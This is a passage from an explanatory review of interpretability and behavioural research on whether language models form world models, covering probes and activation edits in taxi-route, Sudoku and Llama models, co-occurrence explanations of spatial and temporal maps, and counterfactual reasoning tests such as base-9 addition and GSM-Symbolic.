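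They calculated a difference-in-means direction for each intersection by averaging the model's activations whenever the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

They then edited the position. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its goal, and another intersection T is also one move from the goal but in a different direction. The edit subtracts the direction *u* for X from the activation *h* and adds the one for T:

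h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

If the model uses this representation, its next move after the edit should be the one that reaches the goal from T. In 200 such scenes, it chose that move 93% of the time after the edit, 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without an edit. Across a larger set of scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the testable intersections. This is strong evidence that the model has nodes and uses them.

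The evidence for streets is good but less uniform. In one experiment, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the direction for the correct next intersection. In another experiment, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict where a move that way would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time on intersections left out of their training, including for moves the taxi didn't make. These links have a type and a direction, as a semantic network requires. However, the insertion experiment worked much less well on two smaller models, even though the probes could read their streets accurately. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the setup is too artificial because it supplies only one past position, while the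 models normally use several.

The taxi model seems to keep a running estimate of its position instead of adding up all the moves since the start. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position information from earlier tokens lowered the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing the information about which moves the taxi had made lowered it only to 99.0%.

The model chooses among the legal moves using a pair of directions in its activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this pair a goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way, with a median error of 18.1° over up to 12 moves. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the success rate on the most distant goals fell from 94% to 23%.

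The taxi model represents where the taxi is, which moves are legal there and roughly which way the goal lies, which is enough to arrive most of the time. None of the mechanisms described searches the map for a complete route. In terms of the four-part claim, the model has the nodes and many of the links, but it doesn't seem to choose a route in advance by following links to the destination.

### How a good map can produce impossible routes

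Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to superposition. The 4,516 intersection directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48.1°. The overlap does little harm when the signal for the true intersection is strong, but when that signal weakens, background activity can make a wrong intersection the most active, and the model may then choose a move that is legal there.

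The signal weakens most when a taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal. This rarely happens in training, where the median ride covers a distance of 9 moves, but the rides used for the reconstructed map had goals a median of 32 moves away. Positions with at least 60 moves made and 20 still to go make up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in these harder ones, where they account for 57.4% of the rides that leave the map.

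Many of the model's mistakes about its position are harmless, because it tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. If the model confuses two intersections that both allow turns north and east, its next move will still be legal, and the record of earlier positions can help correct the error later.

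To test the explanation, the researchers looked at the activations just before illegal moves and removed the background activity while keeping the signal for the true position. This eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal move, depending on the type of failure. In another experiment, they added the direction for the true intersection after every move:

| | Normal | With position signal strengthened |
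|---|---|---|
| Distant-goal rides that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with 75% worst-case detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

(Their baseline for detours is higher than the 51% in the original paper. They used 1,000 rides and the original code.)

These gains support the explanation, since a model with no usable map would gain little from a better signal of its location. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The edit also gives the model outside help, because the researchers supply the taxi's location after each move, which a system with a fully working world model would have to track itself.

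The reply also offers a different explanation for low compression scores. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes encoded the correct intersection. The failures came later, during continuations that took the taxi into the difficult situations described above. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the goal farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the starting position remained readable in 99.8% of cases. The test seems to measure how reliably the model handles long rides more than whether it treats two routes to one place as equivalent.

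The reconstructed map may mislead for a similar reason. The comparison with randomly corrupted rides assumed that a model with the right map would make random errors. But a model that confuses one intersection with another makes systematic errors and may continue the ride as if it were somewhere else. Such rides would be harder to fit onto real streets than rides with a single random mistake.

The two papers largely agree about the model's behaviour. Vafa and colleagues say a model recovers a world if it accepts exactly the sequences that are legal in that world, and the random-walk model does not. Beckmann and colleagues show that the model can fail this test while containing most of the map. The first result matters for using such a model in navigation, but the second is more informative about whether a model has an internal network.

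### The models that the reply does not clear

Beckmann and colleagues found a good map in Vafa and colleagues' model trained on random walks. They applied the same measurements to Vafa and colleagues' other two models and found much less of a map.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
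| Intersections where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose full set of legal moves is encoded | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error in following the altered compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with 75% worst-case detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The low figures in the first row depend partly on the method used to read the activations. Vafa and colleagues' probes had identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in both of these models. In a separate check on the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time on new rides, compared with 53.9% for difference-in-means directions. The information about position is therefore largely present, but edits along the trained probe's directions redirected the model only 20.5%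 of the time, compared with 35.5% for the difference-in-means directions. The shortest-path model appears to represent the taxi's position in a form that its later computation uses only weakly, or that these edits can't control.

However, the shortest-path model tracks direction reasonably well. A model that represents the direction of the goal and has learned which turns usually come next on efficient routes might produce shortest paths without a precise map. This would explain why the model finds the best route 97% of the time but can fail after a few unexpected turns. On this evidence, the heuristics account describes the model better than the relational account does.

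More training alone doesn't explain the difference, since the noisy-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeated passes through its data, against 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. Random walks do supply more distinct rides, and they leave each intersection in every possible direction, including away from the goal. Efficient routes include far fewer of those turns.

In Othello too, a probe could find most of the board state in a model that didn't use it reliably. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on about 112,000 games from human championships. The random-game version scored 0.98 on compression and played almost flawlessly when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The championship version scored 0.00 and almost always failed when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves. Yet Li and colleagues'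 two-layer probes could read the board from the championship model with an error of only 9.4% at the best layer.

Longer training also seems to help. Two smaller models trained on random walks, with about six times as many tokens as the large one, completed more than 77% of the worst-case detours. One of them also had to predict its own next internal state, and its streets were the easiest to read, with 94.8% of next intersections correct. Beckmann and colleagues retrained the other model to follow its map as it formed. The legal moves and the compass came first, and the precise position came later. After 1,500 training steps, the model encoded the complete set of legal moves for 87% of intersections, but the researchers could read only 9% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. This is the Connect-4 problem during training, since a model can predict many legal moves correctly by grouping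 places that share the same ones before it distinguishes one place from another.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Even a model that tracks the state of its world perfectly may not have learned why that state changes. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without Isaac Newton's law of gravity, which also explains falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

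Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a trained model learns from new examples. The researchers fine-tune the model on a small set of examples whose answers depend on the state of the proposed world, then examine how it generalises to other inputs. A model that already organises its inputs by those states should give similar answers for inputs that correspond to the same state, even when the inputs look different.

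The transformer predicted planets' paths well. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force acting on a planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law, in which the force grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The formulas that best fit its answers also changed between samples of solar systems. The paper concludes that the model behaves as if it had learned separate heuristics for its task.

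This is a strict test, and failing it doesn't show that a model has no world model. A model can continue an orbit by representing only positions, velocities and how they usually change, and nothing in the training required it to represent force. Fine-tuning may also fail to bring out something the model contains. The results do count against the stronger claim, which some researchers hope is true, that accurate prediction will by itself lead a model to the underlying law.

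The 2025 paper also found evidence that sequence models tend to group states by their legal next moves. It criticizes this grouping because different boards can allow the same moves. The taxi model groups intersections in a similar way, but it also has internal directions that distinguish almost every intersection. When it does confuse intersections, the grouping limits the damage. A tendency to group states therefore doesn't prove that the finer distinctions are missing.

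*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers (2026)* examines why a model might keep more information than its next prediction needs. The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers on 20-step walks across a grid, each of which had to end at a fixed point. The walker's position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities of all future steps, so they contain more information than the next-step probabilities alone. After the attention part of the layer, the activations encoded both position and time in nearly the same way whether the grid had one endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles. The feed-forward part then converted this encoding into the next-step probabilities for each version. Recurrent networks, which update a single state after each token, predicted the walks equally well but had no separate stage that encoded position and time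 in this way. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model encodes the world state in a form researchers can easily read.

### Sudoku without cells

Earlier studies of Othello, chess and mazes found models with one feature for each square or cell. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) found a different arrangement in an eight-layer transformer trained on Sudoku. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3-by-3 box of a 9-by-9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once.

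The training data came from 2.7 million puzzles. For each puzzle, the data listed the clues and then the steps a program took to solve it, including its wrong guesses and the points where it abandoned them. After training, the model completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy. But probes for whether a given row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect in the middle layers for all 243 combinations. Probes for which digits each cell could still take were also perfect. The directions for two cells were more alike if the cells shared a row, column or box, which suggests that the model builds its information about cells from what it represents about these larger units.

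The researchers also tested whether the model uses this information. They took 300 boards where it was about to place a particular digit in a particular cell, along with the same boards after that move. Let *x*₁ be the activation before the move, *x*₂ the activation after it, and *w* the direction, scaled to length 1, for the digit's presence in one row, column or box. They replaced *x*₁ with

x₁ + Σ (w·x₂ − w·x₁) w, summed over the cell's row, column and box

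The edit makes the model's activation encode the digit as already present in all three. It changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases. When the researchers made the edit in the third or fourth layer, about three quarters of the new predictions were valid moves on the original board, so the edit hadn't simply disrupted the computation.

Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer use the rules more directly. Each detects when only one digit is still possible in a particular cell and raises the probability of that digit. Together with the edits, these neurons are unusually complete evidence that a model represents the relations that constrain an answer and uses them to reach it.

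The evidence may be so clean partly because the state is easy to compute. To tell whether a row contains a 5, a model only needs to check whether any clue puts one there, whereas a disc in Othello can change colour many times. The solver's steps also show the model how to reason through a puzzle, which a list of finished grids would not. Still, the result shows the risk of choosing nodes in advance. A researcher who had probed only for the contents of cells would have found an imperfect picture of the board and might have concluded that the model had no accurate one.

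### From one small world to ordinary text

These experiments show that training a transformer to predict the next token can produce an internal representation of things the tokens never describe, and that the model can use this representation to choose its output. Editing the taxi's encoded position changes its next turn in the right way, which is evidence against the view that next-token prediction can only yield patterns over sequences.

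These results don't show that a large language model has done the same for birds, relatives or state capitals. Manhattan has fixed streets, eight kinds of move and one correct result for each. The random-walk data contains about a million moves per intersection on average, so the model can learn each one from every direction. Ordinary text covers most subjects far less evenly and mixes true statements with errors, jokes and fiction. Nobody can list all the states of the world that it describes, so researchers can't calculate exactly which continuations a language model should accept.

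Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their tests on large language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged a further statement consistent with one set and inconsistent with the other, and it scored only 0.21 on compression. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The low score is evidence that GPT-4 answered inconsistently, but given the reanalysis of the taxi model, it can't show whether GPT-4 failed to represent the arrangements or represented them but used them unreliably.

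The difference between random and purposeful training data may matter more for language models than any single score. People write with a purpose, so their texts resemble championship games and efficient taxi routes more than random walks. In both domains, models trained on purposeful sequences performed well on familiar tasks but had less reliable world models than those trained on random sequences. However, large collections of text also contain arguments, corrections, accounts of mistakes and many descriptions of the same event, which may provide some of the benefit that random detours give a taxi model. Experiments on Manhattan taxi routes cannot establish which effect is stronger in language models.

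## Do large models' representations of place, time and possibility go beyond word statistics?

The taxi model learned Manhattan from millions of rides that listed every turn, but a large language model has no such record of the world's geography. Its training text mentions places such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea in news reports, novels and travel guides, mostly without giving their positions. Researchers have still found latitudes, longitudes and dates in the activations of large models, along with a distinction between events that could happen and events that could not. The models may have learned something about the world, though places that are close together also tend to appear in the same texts, so a simple count of which words occur together already contains a rough map.

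### A world map in Llama 2

The claim that large language models contain maps of this kind comes largely from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They compiled six lists of names with known positions or dates and ran every name through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained linear probes to predict the position or date from the activation at the name's last token.

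The table gives the results for the largest model. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values the probe explains for names it was not trained on, and 1 is perfect. The error for a name is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is, so guessing would score 0.5.

| List | Names | R² | Error | Error with the whole region or period left out |
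|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last column covers probes that Gurnee and Tegmark trained with one entire country, state, borough, century, decade or year missing. They did this because the map could otherwise come from the probe rather than the model. If the model only had a separate feature for each country, a probe could learn from its training labels where each country is and put every town at the centre of its country.

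The probes' accuracy on dates barely dropped. For countries left out of their training data, the probes still did much better than chance, but their error more than doubled. They tended to place a country in the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinate system, which the probe has to learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They accept that features for regions larger or smaller than countries could produce the same result.

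They also found single neurons whose weights closely match the probes' directions, and intervened on a few of them. In one test, the prompt named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". Fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade that the 7-billion-parameter model predicted for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off a "space neuron", the predictions that worsened most included "Europe" at the end of a phrase about the continent's highest mountain.

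These neurons clearly affect the output. But the interventions didn't test whether moving a place on the map would also change the model's answers about that place's neighbours, climate and time zone. The taxi model passed a test of that kind when researchers edited its position.

### From objects to a whole scene

The world map concerns places the model learned about in training. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) examines positions that a prompt describes, as in "The cup is above the table." The study used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind).

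A linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence contains the word "above". A further test examined whether the relations combine as directions in space do. It compared the sum of the average activations for "above" and "right" with the average for "diagonally above and to the right". Across four such diagonals, the angle between the two averaged 67° in the full activations and 6° after projection onto the few dimensions that best captured the spatial directions. Part of this improvement is automatic, because projecting onto so few dimensions removes most of the ways in which two vectors can differ.

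Tehenan and colleagues then steered the model along these directions and asked it where the object was. The answer matched the new direction in all 300 trials for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected word, so the edit may only have made that word more likely. The result would be more convincing if steering the model to place the cup to the left of the book also made it answer that the book is to the right of the cup.

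Models have more trouble combining many local relations into one layout. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) converts visual scenes into text with coordinates and tests leading models on them. The models did well on questions about one part of a scene but much worse when an answer had to be consistent with the whole, although explicit reasoning helped considerably. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), two models that accept images received different views of the same room and exchanged messages about it. They were best at recognising which objects appeared in both views, worse at working out relations between objects, and near chance at building a map of the room.

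These two studies measure only behaviour, and newer models may do better. They also test maps that a model has to build during the task, so the failures aren't evidence against a stored map of the world.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

A model of the world should include what can happen in it as well as where things are. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this in four kinds of sentence:

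- **Probable:** someone chills a drink using ice.
- **Improbable:** someone chills a drink using snow.
- **Impossible:** someone chills a drink using fire.
- **Inconceivable:** someone chills a drink using yesterday.

Researchers usually test how well a model judges plausibility by comparing the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences, but those probabilities also depend on how common the words are and how natural the phrasing is. One group instead took matched pairs of sentences from two categories and recorded the model's activations at the final full stop. They subtracted the mean activation for the second category from the mean for the first, and called the resulting direction a modal difference vector. In each new pair, they assigned the sentence whose activation lay further along this direction to the first category.

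The researchers built the vectors from one set of sentences and tested them on three others. The original impossible sentences broke physical laws, while some of the new ones described other kinds of impossibility, such as being born with two wings. Another set paired sentences that used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability at distinguishing every pair of categories, and the advantage held on the deliberately tricky sentences. The vectors did worse in smaller models. During training, one model first separated the inconceivable sentences from the rest and only later learned the finest distinction, between improbable and impossible.

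Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how a group of people would divide over a sentence. For each sentence, they fitted a simple regression to people's answers on the other sentences and used it to predict the answers on that one. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, with the predicted and actual shares of people calling each event possible.

| Event | People | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
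|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors also did better than sentence probability at predicting which sentences people would disagree about.

The teacher and laptop sentences contain the same words, so a count that ignores word order can't separate them, but a statistic that includes order could, since teachers come before "bought" far more often than laptops do. The vectors therefore show that the model has information about plausibility that its sentence probabilities obscure, but not that it infers impossibility from how heat or sleep works. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing the vectors on a controlled set of sentences that break different physical laws, and report preliminary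 evidence that adding the vectors steers what a model writes.

### Maps from newspaper counts

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts of the names of the 50 largest US cities were in newspaper text. They then arranged the cities so that those with similar contexts were close together, and the resulting positions correlated with true latitude and longitude. Plain counts of how often the cities' names occurred together gave the same result. Neither method represents space, or anything else about a city except which words appear near its name.

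*Grounding the ungrounded* notes that people located cities more accurately than the early maps did, although better ways of counting narrowed the difference. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that the early maps gave only the cities' positions relative to one another. Researchers couldn't tell from the text which axis was latitude, or whether north and south were reversed.

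Gurnee and Tegmark object that this earlier work covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, whereas their lists contain tens of thousands of places. This is a fair point about precision, but their probes learned which way was north from labelled coordinates. For countries left out of the training data, the probes also got relative positions right and absolute ones wrong. Running a good co-occurrence model on the same 39,585 places would show how much of the fit needs a large language model.

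### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned the co-occurrence explanation into a mathematical theory. Their main example is the months, which many language models arrange in a circle. The theory starts from a standard measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

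PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* in the same stretch of text, and P(i) is the probability of *i* alone. Older methods such as word2vec give each word a single fixed embedding. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that these embeddings capture the strongest patterns in a table that approximates these values for all pairs of words.

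Now suppose that the value for two months depends only on how far apart they are, so that January and March go together as strongly as June and August. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place. The underlying patterns of any such table are waves, and the slowest wave takes one year to complete. For month number *m*, it contributes the coordinates

( a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12) )

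The slower waves put the twelve months in order around a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples. Years of history don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve, and US states form a distorted sheet. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. They also proved that a linear probe can recover a position from a modest number of these waves, so the theory predicts the success of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes.

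When the researchers set all the month–month values in the table to zero, the circle of months survived in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also an ordinary verb.) Other words had preserved it. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

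*Reconstructing Maps from Text* had found that older models of this kind needed places to occur together directly to rebuild a map. The result for months suggests that indirect evidence can be enough when many words share an underlying cause.

Word co-occurrence may also explain the links in the canary network. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the arrangement of general and specific concepts to co-occurrence, using counts of WordNet nouns in Wikipedia.

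### Statistics about what?

The co-occurrence explanation looks like a victory for the text-transformation account. Karkada and colleagues' results do support its emphasis on word statistics, but their explanation of the surviving circle makes it harder to maintain that nothing inside the model stands for the world. They assume that the time of year, *t*, affects how often people write each word:

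P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here *tᵢ* is the word's own season, and *g* is largest when *t* matches it. "Ski" and "December" occur together because people ski in winter. A method that recovers *t* from the statistics of thousands of such words has recovered a fact about the calendar. On this reading, the theory describes how a model could learn part of a world model from text.

The theory weakens one common argument for world models, that if a model's activations contain a map, the model reasons with it. Word2vec also has the circle of months, but it is only a table of vectors. Finding the month four months after March from that table would take a further computation that uses the circle.

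Large language models can also use context, which fixed embeddings can't. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's representations of the months get closer to a circle through the layers. Karkada and colleagues don't yet have a theory of this.

Researchers need questions on which a usable map and inherited word statistics would give different answers. New York and London often appear together in text but are an ocean apart, while two neighbouring villages may never appear in the same document. A model with a usable map should be able to tell which of two obscure towns is further north even if no text compares them. Changing the model's encoding of one town's latitude should then change that answer, along with its answers about the town's winters and day length, but not its answer about the town's population. An edit that only made the model more likely to produce the names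 of northern places would not have this pattern of effects.

### Six months after August

Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" correctly 82% of the time when the gap is no longer than a year. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the model does this by adding ordinary numbers rather than by moving six steps around its circular representation of the months. It converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February.

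The researchers located the small part of the activation that carries the result at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. They copied it between different kinds of prompt. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction, from a question about August into an unrelated sum, made it output 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all the month questions, this worked more than 60% of the time, and the model never output a month.

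The swaps also distinguished 9 from 21. Both numbers correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of months, so the model can't have been using the circle at this stage. The circle for the answer only became readable several layers later. Some of the model's mistakes also fit this account. When asked which month comes twenty months after October, it often reached the right sum, 30, but then failed to convert it into a month.

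This is good evidence of computation in steps, because changing the intermediate sum changes the month in the predicted way. The researchers fitted the relevant part of the activation separately for each task, without training on swaps between sums and months. The model also uses something like a stored link, since it has to know that August is the eighth month. Yet the circle, the structure that looked most like a model of the calendar, played no apparent part in the addition. Models do seem to use similar geometry for some other tasks. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a model that uses a curved representation to decide where to break lines of text. Researchers have to test separately whether a model uses its map of the world to answer questions about places.

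## Do correct answers persist when the training text cannot supply them?

Llama 3.1 8B can usually name the month six months after August, but its training text contains many statements about months, so a right answer alone doesn't show how the model found it. In behavioural tests, researchers change a familiar question so that the familiar answer is wrong, or ask something that no training document answers. The simplest text-transformation account predicts that accuracy will fall sharply on these questions, while the relational account predicts that it will mostly hold.

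Each test removes one kind of help and leaves others in place.

| Test | What the researchers remove | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Altered rules | The usual convention, such as counting in tens | Text about other conventions |
| New names and numbers | The exact wording of a known question | The general pattern of its solution |
| Described graphs | Any memorised route | The links listed in the prompt |
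| Scattered facts | Every statement of the answer | Many indirect clues |
| Open problems | Any published solution | Published methods |

### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models could do and altered a rule in each. One task was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9, a column carries over when it reaches nine, so 27 + 64 works like this:

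7 + 4 = 11 = 1 × 9 + 2, so write 2 and carry 1

2 + 6 + 1 = 9 = 1 × 9 + 0, so write 10

The answer is 102, but in base 10 it is 91. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has learned addition in general should do about equally well in both bases.

A model might also fail because it ignored the specified base. The researchers checked for this by asking for the number after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

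| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Addition | 82% | 23% | 100% | 38% | 63% |
| Addition, with a request to think step by step | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| The same, after 16 worked examples | 100% | 88% | 100% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. This would be expected if the model relied partly on how often it had seen each kind of sum. The worked examples in the prompt removed most of the gap, so GPT-4 could carry out much of the procedure when shown how. Base 9 may also be slightly harder in itself, because its sums have more digits on average.

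In another task, models had to work out the coordinates of objects from their compass directions. When the prompt rotated the compass by 180 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, while PaLM-2's, which was lower on the normal compass, rose from 84% to 91%. A model with a usable map should still be able to place the objects after a rotation, and on this task GPT-4 seemed to rely more on the usual orientation than PaLM-2 did. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, because performance on the altered tasks was mostly above chance and tended to rise with performance on the normal ones.

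These scores are for models from 2023, but researchers still use the test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes the same bases in a broader benchmark, with sums such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8.

### New numbers and small kiwis

A milder change keeps the rules and replaces the details. GSM8K is a popular collection of over 8,000 school maths problems, some of which may have leaked into models' training text. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each one 50 times. They also made harder versions by adding two clauses, and other versions by adding one irrelevant clause. All the models could write out their steps.

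| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74% | 75% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Changing only the names in the questions made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered most models' scores. Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the differences are not statistically significant, because a score on only 100 original questions is uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this conclusion follows from its assumptions but reject those assumptions. Whichever side is right, a model could also handle new names and numbers by filling in the blanks of learned patterns.

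The extra clauses lowered accuracy more for the weaker models, and hardly at all for the best model tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues take the steep fall in accuracy as clauses are added as a sign of pattern matching. But a model that used the right method, with some chance of error at each step, would also do worse on longer problems.

The errors caused by irrelevant clauses are harder to explain away. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The heuristics account fits this error well, since a rule such as "when the text singles out some of the items, subtract them" would often work in school problems.

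School problems also rarely contain irrelevant information, so a model might reasonably assume that every number matters. The researchers tested a version of this explanation by giving models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Those two models, at least, were not failing only because they misunderstood what kind of problem to expect. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier.

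### Finding a route through a described graph

Graph-navigation tests come closest to requiring a search through a semantic network. For example, a prompt might describe which rooms of an invented building have doors between them, and the model must find a route from the kitchen to the attic. It can't recall the route from its training text, so it has to put the route together from the links in the prompt.

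Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues introduced a well-known test of this kind, CogEval, in 2023. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites their paper, whose title ends with "No emergent planning". *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) studied navigation on grids described in text. Models that used a special form of reasoning, which the paper calls a cognitive map, could handle larger grids than they had seen in training, but models that used a conventional chain of thought could not. No general-purpose model in the study could produce useful cognitive maps from up to four examples in the prompt.

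These results are evidence against the claim that the models of the time could plan over any graph described to them. They are weaker evidence about whether those models represented the graph, because a system can hold every link and still search badly, and a model might plan differently from the way the examples demonstrated. Success would also be ambiguous, because the links are in the prompt and a model that writes down one room after another can look up each next step there.

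### A city known only by its distances

A stricter test includes clues in the training data but leaves out the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave only the distance or compass direction between one of these places and a known city, such as a distance of 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney.

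On a globe, that distance puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which one is correct. City 50337 is Paris, but no single statement reveals this. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't identify Paris from its neighbours. They also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures the model had memorised.

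The training data included 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). The researchers then asked what country each place was in, which city it was and what people commonly ate there. None of these questions had appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. As a baseline, they measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about the wrong city, such as "France" when the hidden city was Tokyo. Across ten fine-tuned models, answers were consistently more frequent for the right city than for the wrong ones.

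This is the missing-text test from the comparison of accounts, and the model passed it to a useful degree. It connected a new name to stored knowledge about a real city, much as a model would have to connect "oxynotel" to what it knows about birds. Models that learned two invented facts from separate documents couldn't chain them, but this model had thousands of examples that all gave information about the same city.

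But the model may have answered correctly without solving any geometry. To predict the distances, it needs to produce roughly the same numbers for City 50337 as for Paris. Fine-tuning could achieve this by moving its representation of the new name towards its existing representation of Paris, and the answers about France and French food would then follow. In that case, the inference happened through small changes to the weights during training, and the model did not work through a chain of clues when asked the question. Treutlein and colleagues also favour an explanation based on training. When they put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the original model essentially failed the task.

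Other tasks in the same study are harder to explain as a model giving a new name the properties of one it already knows. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6, could sometimes write the function as code (divide by three and round down) and compute its inverse. But they never learned some functions, and the researchers call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complex structures. Even when predicting the distances themselves, the models were off by an average of 283 km for far-away cities and did worse for nearby ones.

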